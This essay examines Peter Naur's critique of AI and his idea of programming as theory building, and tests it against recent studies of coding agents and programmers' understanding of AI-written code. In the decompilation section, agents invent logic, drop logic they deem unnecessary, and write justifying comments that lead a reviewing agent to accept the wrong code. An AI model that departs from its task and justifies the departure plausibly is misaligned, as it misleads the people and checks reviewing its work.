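# Peter Naur's critique of AI in Computing: A Human Activity (1992)

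## Peter Naur and the 1992 collection

*Computing: A Human Activity* (1992) is a 656-page collection of papers by Peter Naur (1928–2016), a Danish astronomer who became one of the founders of computer science. Most of it concerns programming: languages, compilers, teaching, and how programmers work. A smaller group of essays, nearly all from the 1980s, deals with human knowledge and the mind. In these, Naur denies that rules can capture what a person knows and that the mind works like a computer. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believed both at the time, so the essays amount to a critique of their field. Naur continued to develop this critique for another twenty years.

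### From astronomy to datalogy

According to Sveinsdottir and Frøkjær's *Bibliography of Peter Naur* (1988), Naur worked out the orbits of comets and minor planets as a schoolboy, with guidance from the staff of Copenhagen's university observatory. In 1950 he went to Cambridge for a year, where he designed a program for the EDSAC, one of the earliest computers, that followed minor planets as the pull of other bodies disturbed their paths. His obituary in Communications of the ACM, *Peter Naur* (2016), reports that calculations that could take several hours now took seconds. He took his doctorate in astronomy in 1957 and joined Regnecentralen, the Danish computing institute, two years later.

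Naur was one of the thirteen scientists who designed Algol 60, a programming language meant for any make of computer, and he edited the report that defined it. He described its grammar in a notation that he took from John Backus of IBM and improved. Each rule defines what one kind of expression may consist of. An unsigned integer, for instance, is either a digit or an unsigned integer followed by a digit, so one rule covers whole numbers of any length. Programmers still use the notation, which they call Backus–Naur form. Brinch Hansen (2002), in *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award*, quotes the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that the notation's effect was that, within the decade, people had mechanised the construction of parsers, the programs that work out the grammatical structure of a text.

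Naur had worked on formalisation himself, that is, on expressing things in a strictly defined notation that people or machines can manipulate by rule. He arguably wrote the first article on proving programs correct, a 1966 paper on what he called general snapshots. A snapshot is a statement of the relations that hold between a program's variables at a definite point in the program. Such statements make formal proofs possible, but in his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking* (2007), Naur called it "far more important" that they help a human reader.

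Naur became Copenhagen University's first professor of datalogy in 1969 and held the chair until the end of the 1990s. He had coined the word himself and proposed it in 1966 as a better name than "computer science" for the study of data and data processes. Danes still use it. He won the 2005 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on Algol 60, compilers and the art of programming. The citation does not mention AI, but Naur devoted most of his award lecture to the mind. He remarked on the irony of speaking under the name of Alan Turing, whose test for machine thinking he had attacked in 1986.

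### What the book contains

The selections date from 1951 to 1990, according to *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (2023). Two pieces that bear on AI and the mind appear near the front, and a longer run of them appears towards the end.

| Pages | Piece | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 37–49 | "Programming as Theory Building" | 1985 |
| 49–63 | "Computing and the So-Called Foundations of the So-Called Sciences" | 1990 |
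| 433–49 | "Formalization in Program Development" | 1982 |
| 449–66 | "Intuition in Software Development" | 1985 |
| 468–78 | "The Place of Strictly Defined Notation in Human Insight" | 1989 |
| 485–97 | "Thinking and Turing's Test" | 1986 |
| 498–502 | Review of Donald Michie, *Machine Intelligence and Related Topics* | 1985 |
| 510–13 | Review of Yoav Shoham, *Reasoning about Change* | 1989 |
| 514–17 | "Causes and Human Expectations and Intents" | 1989 |

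Three of these pieces contain most of the argument. In "Programming as Theory Building", Naur argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. "Intuition in Software Development" extends the point to methods and formal specifications, which he thinks rest on an immediate grasp of things that no rule supplies. "Thinking and Turing's Test" argues that Turing began from a mistaken notion of what thinking is. The short piece on causes comes right after the review of Shoham's book, which treats time and causation from the standpoint of AI. The piece dates from the same year and first appeared in the collection.

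Naur's critique of AI grew out of his work on programming. He had watched programmers and studied their diaries, and he wrote in 2007 that this work led him "directly" to questions about mathematics, natural language and human thinking. His interest was older, though, and he had published an article on the electronic computer and the brain in 1954. On New Year's Day 1984, the newspaper *Politiken* published his piece "Man is not a machine – and vice versa".

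### Computing as the building of models

The title *Computing: A Human Activity* reflects Naur's view that data and data processes are useful because people apply them in "building and handling models of reality". His first program is an example. Its data were numbers representing the positions and motions of bodies in the solar system, and its processes calculated their later values. An astronomer who knew how the program arranged its output could read the result as a forecast of a minor planet's position. Someone who knew the machine perfectly but had never heard of planets would have seen only a column of figures. The data serve as a model only for a person who understands both the data and the part of the world they represent, and who keeps the two matched.

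In *Computing*, an essay on the book, Naur's former student Thomas Frisendal quotes radio lectures from 1967 in which Naur said this way of looking at things had two benefits. It frees people from the prejudice that a given kind of problem belongs with one particular representation, and carefully formulating a model strongly stimulates understanding. Naur added that datalogy does not strictly depend on computers.

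One objection is that an engineer could connect the orbit program to a motor that turns a telescope, and the figures would then guide the telescope whether or not anyone there understood them. Naur could reply that somebody had to set up the match between figures and sky, and somebody has to notice when it fails. That is true, but it concerns how the model came about and who looks after it, and does not show that a machine could never take over part of the matching.

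Naur explained what this meant for teaching in an invited lecture at a workshop on university computing curricula in Providence, Rhode Island, in April 1990. He began with the name "computer science", which he said suggests a definite body of insight that teachers can present to students. He preferred "computing", by which he meant building models of aspects of the world out of data processes. Scientists can investigate either the formal or the informal side of this activity. He said the very general theorems of the field are "not the basis of the insight into computing, but consequences of such insight". He therefore thought it most important for students to experience for themselves how data can model significant parts of the world.

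One theorem that helps in judging Naur's claim about theorems is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The result goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Before Turing could prove anything, he had to say what calculating is, so he described how a person calculates with pencil and paper according to fixed rules, and reduced that to the steps of a simple machine. Readers accept the theorem as a truth about computing in general because they find his description right. They could not have learned that from a theorem, and to that extent the example supports Naur.

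A logician can still object that a foundation need not come first in anyone's understanding. People counted for thousands of years before Giuseppe Peano published his axioms for the whole numbers in 1889, yet the axioms are a foundation because the familiar theorems of arithmetic follow from them. Naur's argument does not challenge this sense of the word. It counts against a way of teaching and against the idea that understanding comes from general principles. Naur was more careful about this than the title of the lecture suggests. Meyer (2012), in *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism*, quotes an exchange in which an interviewer suggested to Naur that, in his view, computing has no foundations. "I am not sure I see it this way", Naur answered. He regarded formal techniques as tools that suit some cases and are not "basic in any sense".

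### Science as description

The lecture rests on a view of science that Naur had held since his years as an astronomer. Around 1955 he came upon Bertrand Russell's argument, set out in "On the Notion of Cause" (1912), that science is not centrally about causes. Naur concluded from it that science as astronomers pursue it is a matter of description, and that neither causes nor logic are central to it. For example, the equations for a minor planet's orbit give the planet's acceleration at each moment from the positions of the sun and the other planets. An astronomer can run them backwards as well as forwards, and gets a complete account of the motion without singling out any event as the cause of another.

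Naur carried the idea into computing. He saw description as the crucial issue in the work on Algol 60, and he offered his improved notation as an indirect criticism of how the earlier Algol 58 report had described its language. By the 1990s he held more generally that coherent descriptions are the core of science and scholarship. He thought scientific method, in the sense of rules for arriving at results, was irrelevant.

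Naur saw computing as one form of description among others. It suits a great variety of phenomena, but "human thinking is not one of them", he said at the end of the award lecture. He therefore treated the question of whether the mind is a computer as one about how well the language of programs, stored data and processing describes what happens when somebody thinks. He answered that this language describes thinking badly, and that the American psychologist William James had described it far better in 1890.

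Sveinsdottir and Frøkjær, who were Naur's colleagues in Copenhagen, trace "naive expectations" about replacing human activity with computers to the mistaken picture of the mind. DIKU, his old department, goes further in its online profile *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*, which sums up his answer to whether artificial intelligence is possible as "No". But even if Naur is right that thinking has been badly described, this shows a limit on what computers can do only if a machine must work as people do to match them at a task. The EDSAC is a small counterexample, since it calculated orbits far faster than Naur could and nobody had to suppose that it worked the way he did.

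Meyer, who admires the critique of AI, has a different worry. He asks how anyone can choose between rival theories if science is coherent description and method is irrelevant. Naur did care about evidence, and complained that what philosophers say about mental life has no empirical support. But two descriptions may both be coherent and fit much of our experience, and Naur himself made this kind of choice when he ranked James above all later psychology. Meyer's solution is to follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged whole research programmes by how they develop over time compared with their rivals. Meyer means this to strengthen Naur's case, but it could as easily weaken it, since by that standard an AI programme that kept producing new results would be judged more favourably, however poor its original account of the mind.

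### The AI of the 1980s

When Naur wrote these essays, most AI researchers worked in what is now called symbolic AI, building systems from explicit rules and symbols that people had written down. The idea was already in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name. *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) excerpts the proposal, in which the organisers speculated that people do much of their thinking by "manipulating words according to rules". One of the organisers, John McCarthy, later served with Naur on the Algol 60 committee.

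Expert systems were the commercial form of this idea in the 1980s. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a physician, and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as several hundred rules of the form "if these things hold, conclude that". MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, contained rules about bacterial infections. Under one rule, roughly, if an organism is rod-shaped, does not hold Gram's stain and grows without oxygen, there is evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. A separate program, the inference engine, started from a question, looked for rules that could answer it, and asked the user for the facts those rules required. The approach relied on the assumption that a specialist's knowledge could be put into such rules without serious loss.

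Meanwhile, psychologists were using the same kind of program as a theory of the mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, modelled human problem solving as the application of if-then rules to symbols held in memory. In a talk on his sixtieth birthday in 1988, which Frisendal also quotes, Naur said that computer scientists borrow views current among psychologists, who then cite the computer scientists in support, so nobody gets to the core of the matter. He added that people make an understanding of a phenomenon their own only through concrete experience, not by copying a strictly defined model into a "box" of knowledge.

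Neural networks were another kind of AI, with fewer followers at the time. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical connection strengths, which are adjusted by training on examples. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training such networks in 1986, the year of Naur's essay on Turing, and today's language models are neural networks. The difference affects some of Naur's arguments more than others, because some concern rules that people write down and others concern computers of any kind.

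### Reception

In July 1994 Naur, Frøkjær and Sveinsdottir published a rebuttal in *Computing Reviews* to a review of the book. Brinch Hansen was much warmer in his 2002 award nomination. He found in the essays "great wisdom and a refreshingly undogmatic view of the field", though he conceded that they had been less influential than Naur's work of the 1960s. He listed only technical and educational achievements as grounds for the award. In 2016 *Communications of the ACM* highlighted the book's rejection of the view that programming is a branch of mathematics. This is a fair description of most of the book, but it leaves out the essays on the mind.

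Naur came to believe that the profession was suppressing his views. In 1995 the editor of *Communications of the ACM* refused a letter in which Naur criticised a psychologist's account of word meaning, and Naur resigned from the ACM, the main American society for computing. *Computing Reviews* turned down his review of a book on cognitive science the same year, and he stopped writing for it. He called this ideological suppression, though he did not report what reasons the editors gave. The ACM's own press had published the 1992 collection, including its essays on the mind, and in January 2007 *Communications of the ACM* printed his award lecture, which included his complaint about the refused letter.

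## "Programming as Theory Building": what programmers know that documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), first given as a keynote address in Copenhagen in August 1984, Naur put programmers' understanding ahead of the program text because of what happens when programs change. He argued that programs have to change because the activities they serve change, and he asked what people must know to change a program well. His answer drew on two cases he had seen himself or heard about from people involved.

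### The compiler and the monitoring system

Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group B had to write one for a different computer and a slightly larger language, and decided to build on A's work. Under its contract, B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B sent A its proposals for adding the new parts of the language for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. It had planned patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The members of A saw this immediately and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

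With this help B produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without guidance from A. After about ten years a member of A found that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

The other case concerns a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but regularly had difficulties. The installation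 programmers traced these to misunderstandings of the documentation and easily cleared them up.

### Theory in Ryle's sense

Naur called the experienced programmers' knowledge a theory, a word he took from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A person who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone may fish well or tell good jokes without being able to explain how. Naur's example of a theory is Newton's mechanics. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration must also see how the law applies to a pendulum and to a planet, and recognise other similar cases, before she has the theory. Naur held that nobody could put this grasp of similarity into rules, any more than they could state criteria for what makes two faces, tunes or tastes of wine alike.

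Naur claimed that a programmer who has the theory of a program knows more than any of its documents contain, in three respects. Suppose she has written a payroll program. First, she can say which fact about the firm each part of the program corresponds to, and which facts she left out because they do not affect anyone's pay. Second, she can justify each part, for example by explaining why the program rounds overtime to the quarter-hour. Her justification rests in the end on her own judgement, since even a design rule needs someone to decide that it applies. Third, when the firm introduces a new kind of shift, she can see which existing feature it most resembles and extend that feature.

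Naur used this to explain why programs decay. Programmers can usually make a required change in many ways that all give correct results. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches, like those group B proposed. Naur thought only someone with the theory could tell them apart. Calling a program simple means comparing it with other programs that would have done the same job, and those exist only as possibilities in the programmer's mind.

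### Life, death and revival

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results. Its death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance. If the old team has gone, a new one has to rebuild the theory, a process Naur called program revival.

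Naur claimed that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but he also said that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original and does not quite fit the text. These statements are consistent if he meant that the original theory cannot be recovered, but a new team could still build a workable one of its own. He advised against attempting revival, and thought the team should usually discard the old text and solve the problem afresh.

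Many programmers who admire the essay reject this part of it. Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, replies that reverse engineering is difficult and messy but possible. He thinks documentation usually fails because organisations neglect it once the software works. He also calls rewriting from scratch a tempting mistake, citing the history of the web browser Netscape Navigator.

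### Methods and replaceable programmers

Naur also concluded that there can be no right method for programming. He defined a method as a set of work rules specifying what programmers should do, in what order, in which notation, and which documents to produce at each stage. A theory has no built-in parts or order, so no sequence of steps can be the correct way to build one. Naur still thought that model solutions and techniques of description help to educate programmers, but he wanted programmers to decide which techniques to use and when.

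The essay touches on the mind near its end but never mentions AI by name. Naur complained that much discussion of programming treated the programmer as an easily replaced component in industrial production, controlled by rules of procedure. He cited a study of changes to a large commercial system that did not address whether the work depended on the experience of the 500 programmers who did it. In a related view, people perform best when they follow rules as machines do. Such views, he wrote, "agree well" with the notion that the human mind works like a computer. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions and a status like that of engineers and lawyers.

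This remark is about which beliefs tend to go together, and neither implies the other. A manager can treat programmers as replaceable without having any opinion about the mind. Someone who thinks the mind is a kind of computer can still expect ten years of experience with one system to be very hard to pass on to another person.

### How far the cases support the claim

Naur criticised the advocates of programming methods for never testing those methods in controlled experiments. His own view rested on two cases with no comparison group. Group B may have been less skilled than group A, or may have spent less time with the compiler. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give equally able teams the same program and the same changes to make, and let only some teams consult the original programmers.

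The compiler case supports Naur's claim that able people can have full documentation and still not understand a design. It supports less well his stronger claim that a program's theory "could not conceivably be expressed". The documentation covered the facilities that B overlooked, and B understood them when A explained, so the members of A could put at least this part of their knowledge into words. They also recognized which part of it mattered for B's particular proposal. Documents are still seriously limited, because nobody can write down in advance the answer to every future question. But the case does not show that the knowledge could exist only in a person, and something that could study a program and answer new questions about it might do what A did.

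### Whether coding agents have theories

A coding agent is a language model that can search and edit files, run programs and read the results, repeatedly, until it finishes a task. Naur described what a programmer who has a theory of a program can do, so researchers can check whether agents can do the same.

Some programmers use Naur's ideas to argue that agents cannot have theories. In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, Dave (2025) points out that language models learn from texts programmers have produced, and that for Ryle the text a theorist produces is never the theory itself. He says that people build theories by doing the work and that language models "do not do the work". He regards a model's apparent understanding of a program as an illusion.

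This has some force against a model that only continues text. It applies less well to agents, because they experiment. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent automating the messaging application Telegram. The agent ran a short program that created a channel, looked at Telegram's reply, and then wrote code to find the new channel's identifier in replies of that form. Monperrus analysed 29,260 records of agents' work and found that about a quarter of the lines of code were written to find something out in this way.

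Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, makes the same point from his experience as a programmer. Agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to test them, and an agent sometimes finds a bug before he does. He does not believe anyone could debug a million lines of code without building a theory. But he says that only about a tenth of what agents produce ends up in his work, because most of it does not fit his understanding of the system. He thinks their greatest weakness is memory, because an agent has to build its theory from nothing every time it starts. It is therefore always in the position of Naur's new team with a dead program.

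If a theory is by definition something in a human mind, then the fact that agents have no theories doesn't help us predict how well they will change a program. A follower of Naur can still hold to that definition, and Naur himself called a theory part of each programmer's "mental possession".

*Holding A Theory*, an essay by another programmer, takes a middle position, arguing that a model has no theory of a program but is extraordinarily good at following the traces of one that the program's authors left in the code. An obvious test is to remove some of those traces. Sweigart replaced every meaningful name in a 170-line game with a meaningless one, and two versions of ChatGPT still recognised it as a memory puzzle. He admits that they may have seen the original in training.

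Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) ran a more careful test in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. They gave agents two pieces of code that did nearly the same thing but were disguised to look different, and asked them to move everything the two had in common into one place, leaving only the real differences behind. The agents succeeded less often as each piece grew from 5 lines to 200. Removing the disguised variable names helped them more than removing any other disguise, which suggests that they rely heavily on names. The altered program still behaved correctly in over 90% of cases. Most failures came from shared lines that the agents did not recognise and left duplicated. These failures are close to what Naur described as changes that give the right results but miss the structure.

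*SlopCodeBench (2026)* comes closer to the later history of the compiler. Fifteen agents repeatedly extended their own programs as the requirements changed, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The best agent passed 14.8% of the stages. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few parts of the code, which the benchmark counts as structural erosion, and in about as many runs the code became more repetitive. Code in 473 public projects written by people got worse less often and more slowly, though the comparison is rough because the programs were different. When the agents were given instructions about quality, their code started cleaner but got worse at the same rate.

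Both tests used models older than the best ones of autumn 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The results still suggest that an agent's grasp of a program is a matter of degree. Agents can explain and modify code they have never seen, but they do this less reliably when a change depends on the design as a whole.

### Rebuilding the source code of games

A video game reaches its players as machine instructions, without the programmers' comments and usually without most of the names they gave things. In matching decompilation, people write new source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published game. This used to take a group of volunteers years. For one game, *Snowboard Kids 2*, the programmer Simon Willison's weblog reports that the share of matching code rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025, then to 45%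 in about two weeks after the project adopted a newer AI model and ran it unattended.

By October 2026 such projects were so common that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator, quoted in Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), wrote that AI had broken the community side of the work and turned it into "a hollow numbers game", but also that AI speeds up the work greatly if people guide it and review the code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits agents because a computer can check whether each attempt matches the original. Many of the celebrated projects also built on five or six years of work by volunteers.

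Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes what happened before his project had such a check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). In the first month, three agents rewrote the code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The new code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic that they judged unnecessary. They had also replaced a simple read of a setting from memory with a far slower lookup table. The reviewing agent let such changes through because the others had written comments justifying them.

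Naur treated the ability to justify each part of a program as one sign that a programmer has a theory of it. These agents produced fluent justifications, but for a different program from the one they were supposed to be rebuilding. To tell whether an agent has a theory of a program, we therefore have to check its explanations against that program.

Heumann's solution was to test automatically whether each rebuilt function did the same as the original. Tom's Hardware reports that 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte. Even a perfect match would not show why the designers gave a weapon a certain range, or which parts of the game they expected to change later. An agent can also reach a match by trial and error without knowing these things.

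Testing whether someone has recovered a program's theory requires asking them for something new. Moving a game to a different kind of machine is a modest request of this kind. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people with AI subscriptions kept releasing "half-baked, barely-functional" versions for new machines. But hobbyists had already used decompiled code to make *Super Mario 64* run directly on PCs. Without the original team to teach them, they understood the program well enough to adapt it. This counts against Naur's phrase "strictly impossible" if he meant that no workable theory can come from a text, but it is consistent with his milder statement that revival is costly.

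AI agents can do a lot of work on even very large programs when their results can be checked automatically. Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and that now runs on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating an existing program into another language, so it could compare its version with the original. Naur was mainly concerned with changes that make a program do something new, which can't be checked against an old version.

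### How well people understand code that AI wrote

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents (2026)* concludes from Naur that if agents forget a program between sessions, the human programmer alone must keep its theory. Several experiments have measured how well placed programmers are to do this.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one short task alone and another with a language model. The researchers then planted errors in the code and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The loss of understanding was moderate, and the model cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under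 15. However, each task involved only one function, and participants looked for the errors in the same session, so the experiment provides little evidence about large systems or about what people remember a year later.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something closer to Naur's main concern, the ability to change a program. They had 54 students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Everyone then had to add new features without the agent. The agent's users had built better games at first, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. They did only slightly better on the new features, and this advantage reversed when the researchers adjusted for the quality of their starting code.

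How people use the tools affects how well they understand the code. *Faster but Not Wiser (2025)* studied changes to existing code and found no significant difference in understanding, with scores of 52% without an AI assistant and 48% with one. Participants who actively checked the code understood it better than those who just accepted the answers. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants (2025)* describes an experiment with a tool that attaches short explanations to code as a model generates it. Its users answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for people using an ordinary chatbot. The explanations were written, like the documentation that was not enough for group B, but they came when the reader needed them, as group A's advice did.

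## "Intuition in Software Development": why Naur doubted that rules capture knowledge

In the theory-building essay, Naur argued only briefly that rules cannot express what a programmer knows. He made a fuller argument in *Intuition in Software Development*, a talk he gave in Berlin in March 1985. Beebe's (2026) bibliography of Naur's work lists the talk in a volume called *Mathematical Foundations of Software Development*, so many in the audience probably favoured the methods he was attacking. Naur complained that people in the field treated intuition as an inferior trait that caused errors in programs and should be eliminated by better methods. He replied that notation, logic and proof all depend on intuition, and that they can reduce its errors but cannot replace it.

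### What Naur meant by intuition

Naur used "intuition" to mean grasping something immediately, without reasoning, as people do when they recognise a face or read a word. He also used the word for the knowledge that results, so a person's intuition includes whatever experience and memory she can call on immediately, and it grows as she learns. Most intuition in this sense is so ordinary that people notice it only when it fails, for example when they drop a cup or dial a wrong number.

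Beynon, Boyatt and Chan, in *Intuition in Software Development Revisited*, find a tension here, because if intuition is insight, it is hard to see how acting on it could be hazardous. The tension goes away if "intuition" describes only how a judgement comes to someone, not whether it is right. But then the claim that all reasoning rests on intuition describes what reasoning is like for the person doing it and explains little about what produces it.

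### Capitals, film titles and the rule regress

A logician treats "Paris is the capital of France" as either true or false. Naur thought this left out most of what people know when they accept the statement. If asked for reasons, they may mention that the president lives in Paris, that the ministries are there, and that every book about France says so, without claiming that any of this is necessary or sufficient. They also know roughly what capitals are for and could describe circumstances in which Paris would stop being one.

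The Netherlands supports his point, since its capital is Amsterdam but its government sits in The Hague. Naur went further and said that the question of truth matters only when someone may have lied. That seems wrong, because a traveller with an appointment at a French ministry needs the statement to be true even if nobody has lied. The example works better as a point about storage, because a program that stores only this sentence has very little of what a person knows about Paris.

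Naur's next example was a newspaper advertisement for a film. Danish readers saw at once that the title meant "A Russian in New York", although the first letter of the word for "Russian" was not a Danish letter (presumably it was the Russian Я, which looks like a reversed R). Naur argued that an analysis by rules would have trouble with that letter, whereas a reader uses the whole title to see what the letter stands for. This is a good objection to a program that must identify every letter before it looks up any word, but rule-based programs did not have to work in that order. Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, could use guesses about words and phrases to correct guesses about sounds.

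He also cited an experiment by Henry Ledgard and colleagues with two text editors that had the same functions but different commands. Many participants were surprised to learn afterwards that the editors could do the same things. Naur took this to confirm that people do not separate the form of a text from its meaning. The participants evidently did not separate the two consciously, but their reports are poor evidence about any processing they were unaware of.

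Naur's general argument concerns an even simpler decision, that the marks in front of a reader are a text at all. A reader who applied rules to decide this would first have to decide that those rules were relevant. If she needed rules for that too, she would have to decide whether they were relevant, and so on without end. In the theory-building essay, Naur had taken a broader version from Ryle, who argued that people can follow rules well or badly, so if following them well required further rules, nobody could ever begin.

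This rule regress proves that a skill cannot consist in consulting a rule at every step, but it leaves open whether some mechanism could produce the skill. When a computer reaches an instruction to add two numbers, its circuits add them, and it needs no further instruction about when to carry it out. MYCIN's inference engine likewise applied the rules about bacteria without an endless series of rules for applying them. In both cases the regress stops at a mechanism, and the same may be true in people.

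Naur could still ask who decided that the rules were relevant. Before using MYCIN, a doctor had to recognise that the patient's illness was of the kind it covered. Expert systems worked only within a field that people had marked out for them, which was a serious limitation. But that limitation depends on how much of the work the designers left to the users, and the regress does not show that designers must always leave users to judge whether a case falls within the system's field.

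### Apples, drops of water and household shopping

Naur thought that proofs also depend on intuition. His example was a proof that a basket holds four apples: the basket was empty a minute ago, Susan and Barbara have each put in two apples since then, nothing else has happened, and twice two is four. Somebody had to see that the basket was empty, recognise the apples, and know that multiplication applies. Someone asked for the proof's conditions might say that the basket has no hole and that none of the apples has rotted away. A very cautious person would add that the world must carry on much as before, but nobody could list everything this includes.

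The same counting fails for water. If two drops fall into an empty cup and then two more, the cup will probably not contain four drops, because drops, unlike apples, merge. The arithmetic is correct, but people also have to know which things keep their number when they come together, and they cannot learn that from arithmetic.

AI researchers knew that listing conditions was difficult. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and in 1980 he proposed a form of logic in which a program assumes that things are normal unless its information implies otherwise. This saves the programmer from listing every exception, but something still has to recognize an exception when it occurs.

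Naur used household shopping to show what this means for software. The household keeps a stock plan that sets a minimum and maximum amount for each kind of goods. Whoever draws it up considers average consumption, shelf life and storage space. For each trip, the shopper compares the plan with what remains at home, writes a list, and picks the goods from the store's shelves.

Suppose the household drinks about four litres of milk a week and plans to have five or six litres after each weekly trip. One litre remains, so the household puts four or five on the list. A program could easily do this subtraction. A designer could prove that the household will never run out if it never drinks more than five litres between trips, the shop always has milk, and none goes sour.

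The proof holds only if its conditions are met, and Naur pointed out that no procedure can ensure them against theft or fire. Somebody also had to judge that average consumption was a useful figure and that one spare litre was enough for unusual weeks, and the shopper has to decide whether an old carton still counts as milk. These judgements have to come from outside the stock plan, but not all of them have to come from a person, since retailers already use software that forecasts demand from past sales and reorders goods.

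### The case against formal specifications

Some computer scientists hoped to settle whether a program is correct by writing a formal specification, which states in strictly defined notation what the program must do, and then trying to prove that the program satisfies it. Naur compared programs to cars. We say that a car is in working order when it gives the service we expect in a reasonably wide range of circumstances. If we replaced this with sharp criteria, a car could meet them all and still break down under conditions that its driver considers normal. Similarly, a program's users would call some results right or wrong without hesitation but would be unsure about whole classes of others. A specification classifies those results as right or wrong, but somebody must still judge whether it fits what the users need.

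Naur had made a related case in 1982, when he examined the arguments for formal specifications and found several invalid. He also found fault with a formal description of Algol 60. He thought that too much emphasis on formalisation led programmers to neglect precise ordinary language and simple notations. He returned to the subject in 1989, in a talk at a Swedish workshop on programming logic.

Naur saw a use for formal notation. According to Mathiassen and Munk-Madsen's *Formalization in Systems Development*, he called an expression formal if it consists purely of symbols with specialised meanings, and he regarded formal expression as an extension of informal language. He recommended tables, for instance, because they help programmers make sure they have dealt with every combination of cases.

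Mathiassen and Munk-Madsen describe a project in which such a table worked well. A programmer had to write a module that recognised amounts of money in various currencies, and the structure of the program followed almost directly from a table of valid inputs. In another project, the developers tried and failed to specify how a firm's production planners computed "throughput time". Everybody involved knew what the term meant, but the planners rejected every proposed formula as too simple. They had never computed the figure; they estimated it from experience and from their knowledge of the situation. As Naur would expect, the planners could do this well, but questioning them did not bring out a rule that they had been following.

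### What Naur conceded

Naur allowed that methods could help in some ways. A simple checklist keeps programmers from forgetting things they know they should do. The fundamental way to reduce errors, he thought, is to do work more than once and compare the results. Someone who repeats her own work may repeat her own mistake, so it is better for a colleague to repeat it. Describing a program's logic in a second form also helps, but usually verifies only some aspects of the program. He also accepted that machines need formal notation to construct or verify proofs.

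Naur was much more doubtful about methods that prescribe a notation or an order of work. A notation that does not suit the problem or the programmer may introduce errors, and a fixed order may break the programmer's concentration. He suggested that neglect might cause more trouble than lack of method, citing a Danish investigation of buildings put up in 1979 that found many flaws builders could have avoided with well-established techniques. But this could just as well be an argument for methods, because if sloppiness is the main problem, a firm has good reason to impose rules and enforce them.

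In his award lecture, Naur mentioned that general snapshots, a more modest aid than strict formalism, had helped him find several programming errors in Turing's strictly formal description of his universal machine. Beynon and colleagues report that developers had come to use fully formal methods mostly for fairly small components on which safety depends, which supports Naur's view of what is practical for people. But they also cite research linking programming skill to the ability to apply rules to the letter, as if the rules were meaningless. If so, part of a programmer's skill is holding back her first impression of what a text means.

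### Learning similarities from examples

The regress leaves open the possibility of rules good enough for a machine to execute. Naur also argued against this possibility, using the claim from his theory-building essay that nobody can state criteria for similarities such as those between faces or tunes. He concluded that knowledge which depends on such similarities "could not, in principle, be expressed in terms of rules".

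Neural networks now recognise faces, although nobody has stated criteria for what makes two faces alike. In one common design, the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on sets of three photographs, two of the same person and one of somebody else. They adjust the connection strengths so that, as far as possible,

d(same person) + margin < d(different people),

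where d is the distance between two lists and the margin is a fixed number. After enough training, the network can also compare photographs of people it was never trained on.

A follower of Naur can take this as evidence that he was right about symbolic AI and about why expert systems would disappoint. Engineers who tried to write down what makes two faces alike got worse results than those who trained networks on examples. A network might also have learned to reproduce the planners' estimates of throughput times, even though nobody ever found the formula.

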